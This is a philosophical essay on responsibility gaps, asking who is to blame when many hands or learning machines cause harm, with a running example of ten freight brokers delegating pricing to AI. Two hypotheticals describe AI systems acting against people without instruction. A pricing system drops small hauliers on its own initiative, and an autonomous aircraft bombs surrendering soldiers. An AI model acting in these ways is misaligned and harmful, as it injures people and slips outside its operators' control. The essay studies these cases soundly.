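The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She named four barriers to holding people accountable for harm that involves computers. One was many hands, because teams and companies build systems together, often out of parts that others wrote. The others were that people treat software faults as inevitable, that they can easily blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of programs while disclaiming liability for them. Her cases included the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal.

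Nissenbaum's argument already applies beyond a single organisation. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* makes a similar point about automated cars, whose components and software often come from scattered networks of developers with no clear hierarchy. This makes it difficult to settle in advance who is in command, and so who should answer for the others. But the people in such a network are connected by contracts and contribute to one product, so after an accident an investigator can start from the car and work backwards. The ten brokers, by contrast, bought ten separate systems, and each system may have done exactly what its buyer wanted.

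Thompson himself applies the idea to a whole industry, writing that the financial crisis that began in 2007 shows the problem of many hands "in its most florid form". He lists mortgage lenders, underwriters, investment bankers, rating agencies, regulators and economists among those who could plausibly be blamed. The commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis split on party lines. Democrats tended to blame Wall Street, while Republicans blamed European economies and the US government's role in mortgages. The minority objected that "When everything is important, nothing is", because the majority had named so many culprits.

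The rating agencies were in a similar position to the brokers. Banks paid them to judge how risky a security was, and an agency that refused a good rating would soon have lost the client to another. But Thompson easily finds fault with the agencies, because some of their own analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities, and executives could have lowered the ratings sooner. His case shows that the problem of many hands can extend across an industry, but it leaves open how to judge an industry in which nobody did anything so plainly wrong, as may be true of the freight trade.

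### Two definitions

Ibo van de Poel and colleagues, philosophers who work mainly on the ethics of technology, have defined the problem in two ways. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist et al., 2011), which discusses climate change, defines it as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that we may consider morally problematic. Whether a gap is problematic depends on why we distribute responsibility, and that depends partly on whether we mean backward-looking or forward-looking responsibility. For example, a compensation fund for the hauliers might close a backward-looking gap, but a forward-looking one would remain until someone had the job of preventing the same thing in another trade.

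The definition in their 2015 book is narrower. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes it, the problem arises when "the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome" but none of the individuals can. The book distinguishes five senses of responsibility and gives a version of the problem for each. Two are forward-looking (obligation and the virtue of taking on obligations), and three are backward-looking (accountability, blameworthiness and liability).

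Both definitions find a problem of many hands when a committee makes a disgraceful decision although each member behaved reasonably, because the committee is responsible and its members are not. The definitions can disagree when no collective is responsible. On the climate definition, this may be the largest gap of all, since neither the individuals nor anything above them can bear responsibility. On the book's definition, it is not a problem of many hands, because the first half of the definition requires a responsible collective.

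### Ten firms with no superior

Most of what Thompson relies on in a government department is missing from the freight trade. Under the hierarchical answer, poor as it was, there was at least somebody in charge to hold responsible, but nobody is in charge of ten competing brokers. A government can make rules for them, but it doesn't direct their work and may not have noticed what was happening. Under the collective answer, there was at least a body that could pay a fine and change its procedures, but the ten brokers together are not such a body.

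Personal responsibility should be the easiest answer to extend beyond a single organisation, since it needs only people who cause things and know what they are doing. However, the but-for test becomes awkward to apply. Each broker caused part of the others' losses, but none caused the trade as a whole to move to short contracts, which would have happened without any one of them. Suppose instead that seasonal contracts disappear as soon as five brokers have delegated, and that a sixth makes no difference. Once all ten have delegated, no single broker passes the but-for test for the disappearance of those contracts. Thompson knew of such cases, and in 2017 he modified the test so that an act can count as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other sufficient acts.

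His advice to describe the outcome narrowly also works less well in the freight trade. On the oil rig, the narrower description (someone skipped a safety test) identified a fault. In the freight trade, it is that a broker let a contract run out and offered a shorter one at the going price. We can say exactly who did that, but most people would regard it as ordinary business, not a wrong.

We could draw two conclusions about the problem of many hands in a market. One is that it does not arise there. Each broker is responsible for its own contracts, the ten together are not a body that could be responsible for anything, and nobody is responsible for the state of the trade, just as nobody is responsible for the weather. The other is that the problem is worse in a market than in an organisation, because once we have excused the individuals, there is no firm or department left to hold responsible.

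### Whether a mere collection can be to blame

The first conclusion depends on denying that an unorganised group can be responsible. Giubilini and Levy (2018), in *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, give grounds for this. They take responsibility to mean deserving blame or praise, and set two conditions for a group to have responsibility that does not reduce to that of its members. The group must have an identity, intentions and actions of its own, and these must arise from those of its members. (They use "intention" broadly, to include being able to foresee an outcome.) They conclude that only people acting jointly, such as friends who carry out a plan together, meet both conditions. For a random collection of individuals, they take the usual view that any responsibility is the members' own. Ten rivals who keep their pricing secret from one another are far from acting jointly.

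Giubilini and Levy report an account by Marion Smiley on which a group can be blamed without having acted. It can be responsible because it produces a harm that individuals alone could not produce. The ten brokers seem to meet this condition, but Smiley also expects the group to have control over whether the harm occurs, and the brokers had no way to exercise control together.

*Being implicated* offers a more promising reply, using a variant of Virginia Held's case of the strangers and the injured man. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, each hear the cries of a man trapped under a beam and walk on because the site looks dirty and the weather is bad. Two of them could have lifted the beam, but one alone could not have moved it or fetched help. The man dies. No single passer-by's choice explains his death, since he would have died even if that person had stopped. Yet it seems fitting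 to be indignant at all three over his death because each cared too little, even though they belonged to no organisation and had no joint plan.

If that is right, the book's definition can apply to an unorganised group after all, since the three are together to blame for the death although we cannot blame any one of them for it. But in the example, we assume that each passer-by already deserved indignation for ignoring the cries, and the brokers' directors may not all deserve it. The reply could apply to the last to delegate, and to any others who knew about the closures and took no interest in them, but it is weaker for the first to delegate.

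Hormio reports Garrett Cullity's suggestion, made about climate change, that a collective might act wrongly even if none of its members does. This would cover an industry in which every director behaved decently. But it is hard to explain in what sense ten competitors acted together, and without that explanation we seem to be blaming a sum of separate actions.

### What the climate case supports

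Climate change is the closest precedent, because billions of emitters answer to no common authority and nobody emits carbon dioxide to warm the planet. Hormio calls this a collective action problem. Many philosophers go further and call it a collective harm problem, meaning that no single act appears to make any difference. The brokers face a collective action problem on their original numbers, since each delegation costs every firm 1, and a collective harm problem if the trade tips only once five firms delegate.

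The climate literature favours the view that the problem of many hands reaches beyond organisations. Van de Poel and colleagues developed their first definition by analysing climate change, so it was never meant only for bodies with a chain of command. The 2015 book has a narrower definition but still uses climate change as an example. It can do so because it includes "occasional collections", groups that have no common aim but that we can reasonably expect to organise themselves to avoid harm or do good. Its main example of such a group is close to a trade. It consists of the farmers, agricultural organisations, ministry and European Community that all played a part in a manure-processing facility in the Netherlands. Denying that the problem can arise in a market therefore means reading the book's definition more strictly than its authors do.

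How philosophers use a term doesn't prove that any responsibility is missing, though. E-International Relations quotes the climate paper as saying that "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change". The words in brackets matter, because many people may still have duties even if nobody is to blame for the whole of it. Hormio describes several ways to assign those duties. Darrel Moellendorf would divide the costs by what each state can now afford and disregard past emissions. Elizabeth Cripps assigns the duty to organise to three unorganised groups, the Young, the Able and Polluters. These proposals would have little point if responsibility were already in place. Forward-looking responsibility is the kind most clearly missing, since there is no agreement on who must do what about climate change.

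In the freight trade, too, it is uncertain whether anyone is escaping blame they deserve for the closures. But nobody has the task of bringing back longer contracts, and no broker can do it alone. The second conclusion is therefore better supported for forward-looking responsibility, and the problem is worse in a market than in a department, where a superior could assign the task to someone. The evidence on blame is more evenly divided, and the answer depends on how much each director knew.

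The comparison with climate change is imperfect. John Broome argues that every emission can be expected to do some harm in the long run, whatever other people do. A broker that refuses to use AI may lose its customers to nine firms that do, so its refusal could prevent less harm than a driver's decision not to drive. In other respects the freight trade is much easier to deal with. The ten firms are well known, the hauliers can complain, and one government can make rules for all of them. By contrast, Stephen Gardiner points out that the people whom emissions will harm most have not yet been born and have no influence on policy.

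## Can it be proved that no single participant is responsible?

Thompson's but-for test became awkward once a harm needed only some of the brokers to delegate, so a harm of that kind is the natural place to look for a proof that no single broker is responsible. Suppose that small hauliers live on bank loans and that the banks review the trade once a year. The banks keep lending as long as at least four of the ten brokers still offer season-long contracts, so if seven or more delegate, the banks stop lending and the small hauliers close. The brokers' payoffs are unchanged, so each still gains 4 by delegating whatever the others do, and all ten delegate.

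The hauliers closed, but on the but-for test none of the ten brokers caused the closures. If any one of them had not delegated, the other nine still would have, and seven were enough for the hauliers to close.

The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", gives the opposite answer. It counts an act as a cause if the act belongs to a group of conditions that actually held, that together were enough to produce the harm, and that would not have been enough without the act. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated the idea in 1959 in *Causation in the Law*. Seven brokers were enough to make the banks stop lending and six were not, so any broker forms such a group with any six others. On this test, all ten caused the closures.

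The yearly review matters to that answer. If the banks had stopped lending on the day the seventh broker delegated, the last three brokers would have delegated after the harm had begun, and could at most have helped prolong it.

Any four brokers acting together could have saved the hauliers, because only six would then have delegated, but three could not have. So 210 different groups of four had the power to prevent the closures, but no single broker did. Formal theories of responsibility disagree about whether a person needs that power to be responsible.

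### Being able to stay out of it

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that a person does not need it. They use game theory to set out when someone is responsible for an outcome of joint action, and they give three conditions:

1. The person's conduct was an autonomous choice.
2. It was a cause of the outcome, by the NESS test.
3. The person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

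They make the third condition precise with a score called avoidance potential. An option's score is the number of combinations of other people's actions, among those that could occur if everybody acted rationally, in which the person choosing that option would not have been a cause of the harm. The person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise if some other option scored higher than the one they chose and was "eligible", meaning that others could fairly have demanded it.

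In one example, two snipers shoot the same victim at the same moment, and one of them would have fired whatever the other did. The other sniper could not have saved the victim, but he is still responsible because he could have avoided any part in the death by holding his fire.

Delegating is the dominant choice, so each broker need only consider the case in which its nine rivals all delegate. In that case, a broker that also delegates is a cause of the closures and scores 0, while one that keeps its seasonal contracts is not a cause and scores 1. All ten are therefore responsible for the closures, provided it was fair to demand that they keep their seasonal contracts.

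Braham and van Hees reach the same verdict about herders who overgraze a common pasture because each gains by adding animals whatever the others do. They accept that a herder need not keep all his cattle at home if his family would starve, but they assume that he could at least graze fewer. A broker might likewise have used AI for overnight quotes and kept offering seasonal contracts, at some cost. The plea "we had no choice" depends on how great that cost must be before it is unfair to expect the broker to bear it, and Braham and van Hees deliberately leave that question open.

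They use the theory to argue that it is "too quick" to conclude that nobody in a group is responsible. The people they criticize include Thompson and Philip Pettit, who argued in 2007 that a committee can be responsible for a decision although none of its members is. Pettit's committee decides whether workers should give up pay for a safety device. Like the brokerage's board of three, it votes on three points separately and so approves a plan that every member opposes.

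Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have avoided any part in the decision by voting no on all three points. This makes every member responsible if we can fairly ask someone to vote against his sincere opinion on one point in order to stop the plan. If we can't, Pettit is right. Pettit doesn't say whether we can, so his conclusion doesn't yet follow. Braham and van Hees add that we may be more reluctant to ask this of experts voting on matters of fact than of people voting on their interests.

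This argument works well against anyone who infers a shortfall in responsibility just from the number of people involved. It is a weaker case for blaming the brokers, because Braham and van Hees assume complete information, meaning that everyone knows which outcome follows from each combination of actions and is ignorant only of what the others will do. The broker that moved first did not know that there was a threshold, let alone that it was seven. Braham and van Hees also say only that each broker bears some responsibility, not how much.

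### Being able to prevent it

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, do require power over the outcome. They define a participant as responsible for an outcome if, at some point during the decision process, the participant had a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever anyone else did.

Nobody is then responsible for the closures. If any one broker had refused to delegate, the other nine would still have been free to do so, and seven were enough.

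Naumov and Tao present their definition as a version of a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed in 1969, that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Their version is much stricter. Every broker could have done otherwise by keeping its telephones, but none could have guaranteed that the hauliers would survive. Frankfurt himself argued against the principle, using cases in which someone seems responsible although he had no alternative.

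The paper's more interesting question is what a procedure would have to be like for somebody always to be responsible. Naumov and Tao call an outcome for which no participant is responsible a gap, a formal term that covers good outcomes as well as harms. One of their examples is the launch of American Minuteman missiles. The President authorises a launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have prevented it. If they are not launched, nobody is responsible, because none of the three could have launched them alone.

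A participant is a "dictator" at some point in a procedure if they can guarantee either result from there. An "elected dictatorship" is a procedure in which every possible course of events passes through a point where somebody is a dictator, though not necessarily the same person each time. "Elected" means only that earlier moves settle who the dictator will be. In one example, a dean can decide a question herself or hand it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. She is a dictator from the start, so she is responsible even for what the committee decides, and the committee's members are never responsible.

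Their theorem covers procedures for yes-or-no decisions in which every participant can see all earlier moves. Such a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

One direction is easy. If someone was a dictator at any point, they could have guaranteed the opposite outcome, so they are responsible for the one that occurred. For the other direction, suppose that a procedure has no gaps but that events can unfold without anyone ever being a dictator.

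1. Somebody is responsible for the outcome of that course, so at some point somebody could guarantee a result. Stop at the first such point, and say that Ann can guarantee "yes" there. As she is not a dictator, she cannot guarantee "no".
2. Let Ann play for "yes" from there. Because she cannot guarantee "no", events can unfold so that she keeps her guarantee of "yes" and never gains one of "no".
3. Nobody else can guarantee "no" in the meantime, since two people cannot hold guarantees of opposite results at once.
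4. The procedure therefore ends in "yes". Nobody could have guaranteed "no" after the stopping point, and before it nobody could guarantee anything. Nobody is responsible for this "yes", which contradicts the assumption that there were no gaps.

Ten brokers who choose at the same time are far from an elected dictatorship, because none of them can guarantee the closures or rule them out. Every possible outcome in their trade falls in the responsibility gap, meaning that no single broker is responsible for it.

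The theorem is less restrictive for someone who worries only about harm. Suppose that the hauliers closed only if all ten brokers delegated. Each broker could then have prevented the closures alone, so all ten would be responsible for them, and none would be a dictator. Naumov and Tao would still find a gap in this arrangement, because nobody would be responsible if the hauliers survived, but few people would mind that. For somebody to be responsible for every harm, it is enough that somebody always has a veto over it.

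### When participants cannot see one another's moves

Suppose Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one without being able to tell them apart. Bob could have guaranteed the other result by picking the other straw, but it would be odd to hold him responsible for not doing so. Naumov and Tao therefore hold a participant with imperfect information responsible only if the participant knew how to bring about the opposite outcome.

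The equivalence then no longer holds. A procedure still has no gaps if every course of events includes a dictator who knows how to get either result, but some procedures without such dictators have no gaps either. Every procedure without gaps must have, on each course of events, somebody who could get either result and knows how to get at least one of them, but some procedures that meet this condition still have gaps.

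When all ten brokers delegate, their ignorance makes no difference, because none of them had a guarantee to know about. Ignorance would matter if six had delegated in secret and three had refused, because the tenth broker would then decide what happened to the hauliers without knowing it. It would have the power that the first definition requires but not the knowledge that the second adds.

The theorem also depends on having only two possible results. Naumov and Tao show that with a third, "maybe", a procedure can have no gaps even though nobody is ever a dictator, because one participant can block any particular result without being able to guarantee any result.

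### Choosing in turn

An obvious remedy is to make people act in sequence, each seeing what earlier participants have done. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) examines this for procedures in which everyone acts once, in a fixed order, and considers only responsibility for harm. It covers both gaps and diffusion, which occurs when several participants are responsible for the same outcome and can blame one another.

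In one example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume, and the team is disqualified unless a woman and a man appear in the same colour. If they dress independently and no two match, there is a responsibility gap, since none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann dresses first, then Bob, then Charles, both men could have matched her, so both are responsible, and diffusion of responsibility replaces the gap. If Ann dresses last, she could have matched either man, so she alone is responsible, and there is neither a gap nor diffusion.

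Sometimes no one is responsible, whatever order the participants decide in. In many American states, the clemency board and the governor must both support a prisoner's petition to stop his execution. If both refuse, the prisoner dies, and neither is responsible on this definition, whichever decides first, because the first could not guarantee the second's support and the second could not overrule the first. No order of decisions can remove diffusion of responsibility that already exists when everyone chooses at once.

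Gaps and diffusion therefore do not trade off at a fixed rate, and Jiang and Naumov do not claim that they do. They prove that, if a standard conjecture of computer science is true, no efficient general method can check for either one in procedures described by a compact formula. Checking for gaps belongs to a harder class of problem than checking for diffusion, yet checking that a procedure is free of both is no harder than checking for diffusion alone.

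Naumov and Tao's companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), gives a stricter result for procedures in which participants act one at a time, knowing all earlier moves. Any such procedure without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, and if it has only two participants, one of them must be a dictator from the start. Together with the theorem on gaps, this means that any yes-or-no procedure of this kind that is not an elected dictatorship has a gap in at least one possible course of events and diffusion in another.

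For example, if the ten brokers decide in turn and all delegate, nobody is responsible, because a single refusal at any stage would still have left the other nine delegating. But if the first three refuse and the other seven delegate, all seven are responsible, because each could have saved the hauliers by being the fourth to refuse.

Another remedy is to give one participant control of several decisions. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, imagine three factories that must each dump waste into one of two neighbouring lakes, where any lake that receives two loads loses its fish. No factory can guarantee that all the fish survive. If the factories act in turn and one company controls the last two, that company can guarantee it, so it is responsible whenever fish die. Giving one company control of the first two does not close the responsibility gap.

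A company that owned any four of the ten brokers would be responsible for the closures in the same way. It would probably still let them happen, because each system it bought would earn one of its firms 5 and cost all four firms 1 each, for a net profit of 1. The hauliers would still go out of business, although they would have somebody to hold responsible.

### Several verdicts on the same trade

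Mohsen and Naumov also compare other definitions, including one that makes a participant responsible for "seeing to" a harm if his act removed the last chance of avoiding it. Under this definition, only the seventh broker is responsible if the brokers choose in turn, and nobody is if they choose at the same time.

Another definition depends on whether people made their best effort. Suppose three people vote by secret ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all three vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat by changing only their own vote, yet most people would hold all three responsible. They are also responsible under the best-effort definition, because a vote to spare the cat could only have helped. By the same reasoning, all ten brokers are responsible, since refusing to delegate could only have helped the hauliers. This definition makes sense only where everybody acts once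 and at the same time.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) starts from the fact that, under the guarantee definition, nobody is responsible in many group decisions. A person is second-order responsible if nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense but that person could have ensured that somebody would be if the harm occurred. Third and higher orders follow the same pattern. When the brokers choose in turn and all delegate, nobody is responsible at any order below the fourth, at which each of the first seven brokers is responsible. A refusal by any of them would have been one of the three needed before every later broker could single-handedly save the hauliers.

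| Who is responsible when all ten delegate? | Choosing at once | Choosing in turn |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Nobody | Nobody |
| NESS cause | All ten | All ten |
| Braham and van Hees's conditions | All ten, if refusing was a fair demand | Not worked out |
| Power to guarantee prevention | Nobody | Nobody |
| Seeing to the harm | Nobody | The seventh |
| Best effort | All ten | No verdict |
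| Higher-order responsibility | Nobody | The first seven, at the fourth order |

Depending on the definition of responsibility, one can prove that no single broker is responsible or that all ten are, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one definition over another. The cat case is a reason not to use the guarantee definition as an account of blame, since that definition clears three people whom almost nobody would clear. It is more useful for identifying who had the power to stop a harm, which helps in deciding who should have the task of preventing the next one. Counting coalitions cannot settle whether it matters morally that a single refusal would have saved no one.

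### From ballots to markets

The arithmetic is the same in the freight trade as in voting, though much else differs. Seven delegations have the same effect as a majority, and four refusals have the same effect as a blocking minority.

Voters know the rule that turns their votes into a decision, and the body that made the rule can usually amend it. The threshold of seven delegations for closing the hauliers resulted from banks' habits rather than anyone's decision, and the brokers may have learned of it only afterwards. The brokers also have no procedure to amend, so they cannot adopt a better one, as a committee could after reading Naumov and Tao.

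Voters also vote on the outcome itself. The three people with the cat wanted it dead, and that may be part of why we readily blame them. A broker that buys a pricing system wants to win loads, and it would buy the same system if there were no small hauliers. The best-effort definition treats the two cases alike because it counts only the harm, not what else the participants stood to gain or lose.

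A vote is also final, whereas the banks review the trade every year. Brokers that delegated last spring can return to seasonal contracts before the next review, so the question becomes whether they could still reverse the outcome rather than whether they could have prevented it. Four of them together could do so in time for any hauliers still in business. Contracts also shorten gradually, from a season to a month to a few days, and the theorem on elected dictators does not cover outcomes that come in degrees.

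The largest difference is that a market, unlike a committee, has no list of members, and every definition here applies only to the people the analyst has included. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with a neighbour who promises to water a plant and forgets. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, and we leave her out only because we never expected her to. Leaving the government out of the freight trade is harder to justify. If it could have required seasonal contracts by law, it had the power that every broker lacked. In that case, once we include it, there is no gap even on Naumov and Tao's definition, because the government is responsible for the closures.

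## Do learning machines leave harm for which nobody can be blamed?

Every definition used to clear or blame the ten brokers starts from what each broker chose. But a director who hands her contracts to an AI system does not choose what the system does next. Suppose several small hauliers cancel loads in a snowy January. One broker's system learns from the cancellations and, without being told to, stops renewing contracts with any firm that has fewer than five lorries. The woman with three lorries loses her contract in March. She no longer has to untangle the choices of ten competitors, because her complaint concerns one decision at one firm, but she may still find nobody to blame.

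Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), explained how this can happen. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for something only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual, which describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results. If it doesn't, the maker is.
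3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use. Nobody can describe in advance everything it will do, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible, and it would be unjust to blame them.

Even a candle has an unwritten manual of this kind. The person who lit the candle is responsible if it burns down a house in ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

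Matthias thinks that programmers lost control gradually. Someone who writes a conventional program can inspect and correct every line, so the errors are the programmer's own. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly, and its makers can only give it examples and check its output. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and the training may never end. When a system acts out of its maker's sight, the maker may not hear about an error until much later.

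One of Matthias's cases is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. She misses a meeting, and her company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted its own settings to suit the building. The manufacturer may even be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have foreseen this wait. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be to blame for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

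### What the director has to foresee

Matthias assumes that a person can be blamed only if they can predict the particular thing that goes wrong. He considers a weaker kind of prediction, such as knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and rejects it because it does not rule out errors.

But we often blame people who knew only the odds. A drunk driver doesn't know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. Suppose the supplier tells the director that her system will wrongly end about 3 contracts in every 100. With 400 hauliers under contract, she can expect it to wrongly drop about 12, though she can't say which. If a clerk could have caught most of these mistakes for a modest wage, it is hard to see why the director should escape blame for them. Matthias himself calls errors an unavoidable feature of reinforcement learning, so a buyer who knows this should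 expect some, even if a particular error surprises her.

The director has a better excuse for what happened to the trade as a whole. Her supplier can test its system on old contracts and estimate how often it will go wrong, but it can't easily test how ten systems from different suppliers will respond to one another, because they have never run together. So she may have had a fair idea what her system would do to her own hauliers but no idea what ten such systems would do to season-long contracts. This excuse is weaker for the brokers that delegated late.

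Matthias also believes that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks such as traffic control or planetary exploration. The brokers' work could be done without them, as clerks had done it by telephone for years. Matthias adds that people cannot supervise some machines, either in principle or for economic reasons. At first only the economic reason applied to the brokers. Staff could have read each decision before it took effect, but the directors gave up that control because of competition.

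### A weapon that chooses its own targets

The philosopher Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI system that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction. The system may, for example, have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers three candidates for blame:

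- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns will in any case make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon into battle, as an officer does when firing artillery that may miss. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons of 2007. He thinks that it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it.
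- The machine could be to blame only if we could punish it, and for that it would have to be capable of suffering in a way that moved us to sympathy. Sparrow doubts that any machine will reach this point. If one did, we would have to care about its death as we care about a soldier's, and there would be little reason to send it in a soldier's place.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves. He thinks a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it. He allows for accidents, but not for a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. An army that uses one is therefore unfair either to its victims or to the officer who takes the blame for something he could not control.

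Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that somebody must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give victims' families someone to question. It is less clear that the volunteer would deserve blame for a bombing they had no part in.

Sparrow's conclusion does not apply to freight, because it rests on what we owe to people we kill, and few people think someone must be to blame for every lost contract. His account of how armies come to give up human oversight applies much better. Waiting for a person's approval slows a weapon down, and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and that person. Once one country has weapons that need no approval, Sparrow writes, every other country has a powerful incentive to build them. Human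 approval is therefore one of the first things competitors have reason to drop, although it would have kept somebody responsible.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one gap, in culpability, and that AI contributes to three others:

- In a culpability gap, the people who contributed to a harm all have a legitimate excuse. The director could not have predicted that her system would drop every firm with fewer than five lorries.
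- In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why. The clerk who telephones the haulier with the news can't tell her the reason.
- In a public accountability gap, a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens. The county council picks hauliers to grit its roads with a system from a private supplier, which won't reveal how it works.
- In an active responsibility gap, people who make or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or the motivation to carry it out. The engineer who built the pricing system thinks that what happens to hauliers is the brokers' business.

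Learning is only one cause of these gaps. Companies keep their software secret, public bodies leave decisions to outside contractors, and engineers may never have learned to think of social effects as part of their job. Large bureaucracies produced such gaps before learning machines existed. These other causes matter for current AI because many systems that use large language models do not learn once they are in use, though they remain hard to predict and explain.

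The distinction also helps the haulier decide what to ask for. A rule that brokers must give a reason for every contract they end would help with moral accountability, but it would not make anyone culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think culpability gaps matter partly because people who expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful, and partly because victims are less likely to receive compensation. Both concerns could be addressed even if nobody deserves blame. A fund could compensate hauliers, and a fine could encourage care.

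Competition affects the active responsibility gap most directly. One example in the literature is a soldier who knows that he must use a weapon lawfully but cannot resist pressure from his superiors to use it unlawfully. A director may likewise know what her system is doing to hauliers and wish it would stop, but believe that she would lose her customers if she stopped it and her competitors did not stop theirs.

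### The argument that gaps are impossible

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who deny that there are any responsibility gaps, support this with an argument that the very idea is incoherent. Put in terms of a machine or an organisation that does harm, it runs:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. There is no human being whom we can blame for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
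4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. So the first two claims cannot both be true.

As stated, the second claim excludes only human beings from blame, so both claims can be true if the artificial agent itself can be blamed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that this may be so for a firm, which they usually regard as a moral agent. The claims contradict each other only when the agent cannot be blamed, as with a pricing system.

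The argument then depends mostly on its fourth step. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks derive it from the general principle that "reason implies can", meaning that nobody has a reason to do the impossible. I have no reason to travel back to last Tuesday, however useful that would be, because I can't. The principle is plausible, but "possible to attribute blame" may mean either that somebody is able to blame someone or that somebody can do so justly. The first is nearly always possible, since the haulier can blame the director, the engineer or the prime minister. People who believe in responsibility gaps don't deny this, but they say that she would be treating whomever she blamed unjustly.

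The phrase may instead mean that there is someone she could justly blame. The fourth step would then contradict what believers in gaps say, but it would no longer follow from "reason implies can", because it is possible to blame someone unjustly. It would be a further claim, that there is never a reason to blame unless somebody deserves it, and believers in gaps need not accept that. The haulier might have a reason to want someone to blame, just as a creditor has a reason to want money from a company that no longer exists.

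Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that this is only a reason to wish for a culprit, and that blame is not fitting unless it fits somebody. They may be right in their sense of "fitting", which they tie to reasons for attributing blame, but the result is then partly a matter of definition. They also quote a definition from Johannes Himmelreich that does not use the word. On his account, there is a gap if a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human would have been responsible had they done it. This definition is not contradictory, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object to it instead as a misleading comparison, so the incoherence argument does not work against every version of the idea.

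### Blameless harm, and blame further back

Sparrow points out that a human pilot who bombed the surrendering soldiers would have faced a charge of war crimes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this kind of reasoning "the anthropomorphic mistake", and their objection is a good one. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a small child than an adult pilot, and we don't think anything is missing when a small child isn't blamed. In the freight case, even an adult would not deserve much blame, since a clerk who let the same contracts run out would have been doing ordinary business.

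Some harm happens without anyone being to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses although its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts this as long as the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that with AI it is difficult to say what counts as a reasonable precaution. Engineers have long-established standards for bridges, but the behaviour of an AI system may depend on its manufacturer, programmers and users, and the law has not yet settled what each of them should foresee.

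Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also write that a blameless accident falls within the range of morally acceptable risk, however harmful it is. The closures of the small hauliers are a reason to doubt this. Perhaps no director was to blame for them, since each had a good excuse. But a rule on contract lengths might have prevented them with little sacrifice, and a harm that somebody could have prevented so easily is not obviously acceptable. The directors' individual excuses don't show that the arrangement they worked under was good.

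Where there is blame, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people often look for it in the wrong place. They distinguish an artificial agent's operators, who contribute directly to what it does, from its enablers, who make its actions possible. In one example, a factory machine fails and injures a worker. The people running the factory floor have an excuse, because installing the safety measures was not their job. The safety officers and facility managers, whose job it was, are indirectly to blame. A self-driving car has no operators, but its engineers may have been negligent.

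They also reject the worry that people could deliberately use machines to escape blame. Someone who sets up a machine to do wrong for him is to blame for setting it up. If a broker bought its system so that it could say "the computer decided" when it dropped hauliers, the director could not use that as an excuse.

For the three-lorry haulier, the enablers include the director, the operations manager, the engineer and the software company. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also include regulators, and mention competition agencies among the institutions that shape the conditions under which artificial agents operate. But blame passes back only to someone who was at fault earlier. The drunk driver is an easy case because everybody knows what alcohol does. A director who signed for the system in its first year may have decided carefully with the information available. If so, the search may find another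 person with an excuse at each stage, and the argument does not guarantee that it will find someone to blame.

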